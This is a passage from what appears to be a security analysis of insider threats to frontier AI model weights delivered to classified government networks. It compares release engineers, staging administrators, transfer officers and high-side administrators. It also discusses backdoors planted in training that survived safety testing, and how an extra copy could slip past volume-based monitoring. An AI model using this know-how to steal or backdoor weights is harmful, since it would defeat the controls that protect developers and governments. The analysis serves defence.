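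| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About half a megabyte | The air gap | Bypassed by permission, probably through trusted staff or contractors | Trouble on an infected customer's computers |

In the cases where people took files out, no automatic control is publicly known to have detected the theft in progress. Most of the thieves were discovered because of what they did afterwards, such as publishing the files, selling them or talking about them. Monitoring may have stopped other people early, and agencies would have little reason to announce it, so these cases don't measure how often the controls work.

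This selection problem is more serious for weights. Stolen documents tend to appear somewhere, and stolen exploits may turn up in an attack. A foreign laboratory could run a stolen frontier model on its own computers without showing it to anyone outside, or could use it to help train a model under another name. The owner would be much less likely to find out than the CIA or Trenchant were.

There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing frontier weights from a classified network. That is only mildly reassuring, because such models have been in classified use only since about 2024 and thefts by insiders can continue for years. Williams, for example, stole from his employer for 40 months before the FBI confronted him.

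## Whether an insider could use the transfer path to steal or alter weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Any assessment of the insider risk to weights therefore relies on how the transfer path works and on comparisons with thefts of documents and code.

The few people on the transfer path who handle the model unencrypted could probably steal a usable copy. Altering the model undetected would be harder, and the person best placed to do it is an employee of the developer acting before the transfer begins.

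### A secret that starts on the low side

Governments built classified networks to stop secrets getting out and malicious software getting in. In the NIST catalogue wording that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, boundary checks look for malicious code, information that should not leave its source network, and executable code that could disrupt the destination.

This scheme fits a delivery of weights badly because the weights are valuable secrets that start on the low side and move into the classified network. Some of the strongest controls, such as SIPRNet's block on writing to removable media, therefore protect them only after they arrive. Until then, the weights are ordinarily a trade secret, and the rules for classified material don't require anyone to guard them as government secrets.

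Suppose a developer sends a new version to a contractor, which will pass it through a cross-domain solution. The contractor keeps the files on a staging server while people check and approve the delivery. After the transfer, complete copies could exist in the developer's release storage, on the staging server, in the staging server's backup and on the classified server. Only the last is on the classified network. The staging server could be an ordinary company machine with an internet connection, and its backup could be kept for months after the delivery. Suppliers do not seem to have described their staging servers publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how common such setups are.

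Delivery by drive has the same problem, because the rules for classified media normally apply only once someone connects the drive to a classified computer. The strictest handling therefore begins after the part of the journey when the drive is probably easiest to steal.

Staging areas usually protect the destination from incoming files. The draft SL5 standard, for example, requires all outside data to stay in a separate staging area until it has passed screening. But weights also need protection from the people who run the staging area.

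Developers differ in how well they secure their side of the transfer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to securing their weights against insiders and criminal groups, while others have made no public security commitments. Developers also lack governments' classified threat intelligence, so a company might not know that a foreign intelligence service was interested in its release team. An agency could partly address these weaknesses through a contract that requires encryption before the weights leave the developer and a deletion date for every staging copy.

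### The argument for theft

The argument that an insider could steal weights has five premises:

1. A model needs updates, so the transfer path stays in place for as long as the government uses it.
2. Some people on the path have permissions that other users lack.
3. Those people handle complete copies of the model.
4. The checks can't tell an authorised copy from an extra one.
5. A stolen copy works outside the network.

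If all five hold for the same person, that person could take a working model.

There is good public evidence that sites need updates, since suppliers often replace both models and safety filters. Repeated deliveries don't require a standing path, because a site can lock the equipment away between deliveries and authorise each one separately. That would help, but the same staff, accounts and keys would remain from one delivery to the next, and these give an insider most of their advantage. The site could also send filters by a separate route with a low size limit, so that filter updates, which are the most frequent, would involve nobody who can reach the weights.

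The special permissions of data transfer officers are also publicly documented. Defenders of the current system can reply that these people are few, hold clearances and face prison if they steal. The number of people who use a model is a poor guide to the number who could take its weights. OpenAI puts the number of scientists at the US national laboratories at about 15,000, but a scientist who can only send prompts to o3 has no access to the weights file.

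Some company staff have clearances too. OpenAI promised the laboratories help from cleared researchers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Anthropic said in a court filing quoted by longform.social that the government had consistently cleared its staff for classified work, and that those clearances remained in place after the dispute with the department began.

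A clearance is some evidence that a person is trustworthy, but Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all had one. Some people on the transfer path may not have one, since handling an unclassified trade secret does not by itself require a clearance. The threat of prison presumably deters many people, though it did not deter Williams.

There may also be more insiders than managers think, and a site can't rely on having few unless it knows who they are. In 2018, the DoD Office of Inspector General sampled users of classified networks that held missile-defence data. Administrators of one network could not produce an access request form for any of the 33 people sampled. On two others, forms were missing for 23 of 44 people and 22 of 65. The forms were for ordinary accounts, not transfer permissions, and the audit is eight years old.

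Whether an insider handles a complete, readable copy of the weights depends mostly on encryption. Couriers and anyone else who has an encrypted drive but no key can't read the weights. The people who can are whoever prepares the delivery before encryption, whoever runs the computer that decrypts and scans it, and the administrators of the machines that run the model. The number of such people at a real site has to be inferred.

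The fourth premise is that a site can't find an extra copy of a model by inspecting files, because an unauthorised copy has the same hash as the authorised one. The site therefore has to track each time someone copies the model. A 2016 directive from the Committee on National Security Systems, cited in the same DoD Office of Inspector General audit, requires agencies to log and monitor the use of removable media and to attribute downloads to individual users. Drive inventories and a second person at each transfer add to the record.

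Such records should work well on the high side, where a single terabyte-sized write would stand out. They work less well on a staging server, which exists to copy models. Suppose that the server handles 12 one-terabyte deliveries a year and reads each one three times, to check it, package it and send it:

12 × 3 × 1 TB = 36 TB

One extra copy would add less than 3% to the year's traffic. An alarm for unusually large volumes could easily miss it, much as the NSA's alerts missed Snowden. Someone would have to match every read to an approved delivery to catch it. The premise is therefore mostly right about the low side but mostly wrong about a well-run high side.

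Anyone with suitable hardware and software could run a stolen copy. Outsiders already run openly released models as large as Kimi K2. A closed model may depend on the developer's own software, which a thief would have to steal or rewrite, but a state or a rival developer could probably do either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that a stolen one might run without any of its safeguards. The copy would lose value as newer models came out, so a thief would have less time to sell it, but it would still be worth something.

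The argument therefore holds for people who can reach the unencrypted weights, especially where copying is routine. It shows that theft is possible but gives little indication of how often anyone would try. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence community research programme, gives some evidence of motive. It describes a Google employee charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start his own company in China and an engineer whom Yahoo accuses of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code, but it does not mention model weights in either case.

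### The argument for tampering

Someone who wants to alter a model needs a different kind of access. This argument has three premises:

1. The path brings files into systems that government users trust.
2. Some insiders can influence what the developer signs or the government approves.
3. A harmful change may pass the tests.

Delivered models end up in trusted systems, but it is less clear how much damage altered weights could do there. In a simple format such as safetensors, the file can't run code, so the harm would come through the model's answers. For example, the model might write flawed software or leave a report out of a summary. An agency can limit this by having people check anything important before they act on it, but people who have used a reliable model for months may check less carefully. The executable software that arrives with the weights is a more familiar danger, and existing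 checks suit it better.

Signatures are the main answer to the claim about influence, since they expose any change made after the developer signs. According to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing*, Anthropic's Ramasamy told the California court that updates to Claude would also need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. The provider is apparently Amazon Web Services.

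These approvals are a good defence against a supplier that tries to push out an update on its own, but a weaker one against a bad model that the developer has signed in good faith, because both approvers may be relying on the same signature and much the same tests. Someone could cause the developer to sign such a model by influencing its training, without having to sign anything themselves.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that even junior insiders could substantially threaten AI models. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of one of its models. As far as is publicly known, the intern disrupted research and did not plant hidden behaviour. No US supplier has published how many people could influence a model before it is signed for government use, so the premise that a junior insider could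 do so is plausible but partly inference.

Researchers have planted backdoors that survived standard safety training, which supports the claim that a harmful change may pass the tests. A saboteur would still need skill, because a crude change would probably make the model noticeably worse, and a site that compared the old and new versions would have a fair chance of catching it. The researchers also controlled the whole training process, which few employees do. There is no publicly confirmed case of an insider adding a hidden trigger to a frontier model on a classified network.

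Fewer people could tamper with the weights than could steal them. Theft requires access to readable weights at any one point on the path, while tampering requires influence over the model before the developer signs it or control over what the site accepts afterwards. Most of the people who carry, store or copy a delivery have neither that influence nor that control.

### Four insiders compared

The risk looks quite different from job to job. A release engineer at the developer prepares and signs each new version, and a staging administrator at a contractor runs the server that holds it until transfer. A data transfer officer moves it onto the classified network, where a high-side administrator maintains the machines that run the model.

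The table assumes that the developer encrypts the weights for the destination and that signing and transfer each require two people. No public source confirms that any current delivery meets both conditions.

| Insider | Controls against theft | Controls against tampering | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release engineer | The developer's limits on outbound data and removable media | A second approver for each signature, and the site's acceptance tests | Access to readable weights, and influence over the model before signing |
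| Staging administrator | Encryption, with the key only at the destination | The developer's signature | Power to delay or lose a delivery, and any task that needs the weights unencrypted |
| Data transfer officer | Two-person handling, drive inventories and transfer logs | A signature check by the machine that runs the model | Collusion, or a careless partner while the weights are unencrypted |
| High-side administrator | The write block, and no authority to transfer data | An approved list of hashes that two people must change together | Readable weights in memory and backups, and control over settings |

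The government's controls have the least effect on the release engineer, who routinely handles readable weights on the developer's network and would not need the classified delivery to steal them. The engineer may not have to undergo government vetting, and the SL5 draft expresses doubt that private vetting is enough against a hostile state. The delivery gives foreign intelligence services another reason to recruit the engineer, who could affect a classified system without entering a classified building.

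The risk from the staging administrator depends almost entirely on whether the developer encrypts the weights. Nobody at the contractor can read an encrypted file. Without encryption, the administrator, who may not have a clearance, has a complete model on a low-side machine where copying is normal.

A contractor may want the weights unencrypted so that its engineers can fit the model into a product, for example by converting its format or rounding its numbers to make it run faster. Either change would invalidate the developer's original signature. If the contractor signs the converted version itself, its staff can both copy the model and decide what counts as genuine. It would be safer for the developer to convert the model before signing it, or for the contractor to convert it on the classified network under the government's controls.

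The data transfer officer most resembles the insiders in past leaks, because the job includes permission to use removable media. However, the officer handles the weights only briefly, and most steps leave a record. The weights are most exposed on the stand-alone computer that scans the delivery, where they are readable for a time. The officer could do little to get an altered file through if the machine that runs the model checks the signature again itself.

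The high-side administrator has daily access to readable weights, and the write block is the main obstacle to taking them. That obstacle is much weaker if the administrator is also a data transfer officer, which the NSA allowed when auditors visited in 2016.

Locks are not fully reliable either. At one missile-defence site in 2018, the DoD Office of Inspector General found an unlocked server rack with a sign requiring the door to stay locked at all times. Staff had been working on a fault and had not told the assistant security manager when they finished. Better hardware may eventually reduce the need to trust administrators. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-resistant module for holding weights eighth in importance among AI security priorities, but according to the paper, engineers have yet to design and build one.

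Encrypting weights before they reach a staging server is probably the easiest large improvement. Protecting weights from release engineers and high-side administrators is harder, because their work on current systems usually gives them access to readable copies.

### A few crossings or a constant connection

Someone could accept both arguments and still think that the classified path is one of the safer places for a model. A commercial cluster serves customers over the internet all day, so attackers anywhere in the world can keep probing it. A classified site might take one delivery a month. If each involves eight hours of handling, the yearly total is:

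12 × 8 hours = 96 hours

Ninety-six hours is about 1.1% of a year. An agency can afford guards, a second officer and a careful review of every log entry for that long, but it would struggle to pay for them all year. On a related point, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that models developers run only for their own staff would be no easier for outsiders to steal than publicly deployed models, and possibly harder.

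This is a good argument about outsiders and about the crossing itself. It is weaker for high-side administrators, who may have access to the weights throughout the year. It also overlooks the fact that the classified copy usually exists in addition to the commercial ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of theft is 2% from the commercial cluster and 0.2% from the classified path, and that the two are independent. The chance that someone steals the model from at least one of them is:

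1 − 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%

In this example, the classified path is ten times safer than the cluster, but using it still raises the developer's total risk by about a tenth. A thief who could choose would probably try the cluster. However, the cluster may have no copy of a version made only for the government, such as Claude Gov, so a thief who wanted that version would have to target the developer's internal systems, the transfer path or the government's own installation.

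The air gap's advantage is clearer for tampering than for theft. On an ordinary connected service, an insider at the developer might change the model and change it back before anyone checked. On a classified network, altered weights must be delivered to the site, which can keep a copy of what it received. If the model later misbehaves, investigators can test those weights, check the signature and question the people who approved them. The advantage is smaller for filters and settings that cleared company staff can change from inside the network, unless the site records those changes just as carefully.
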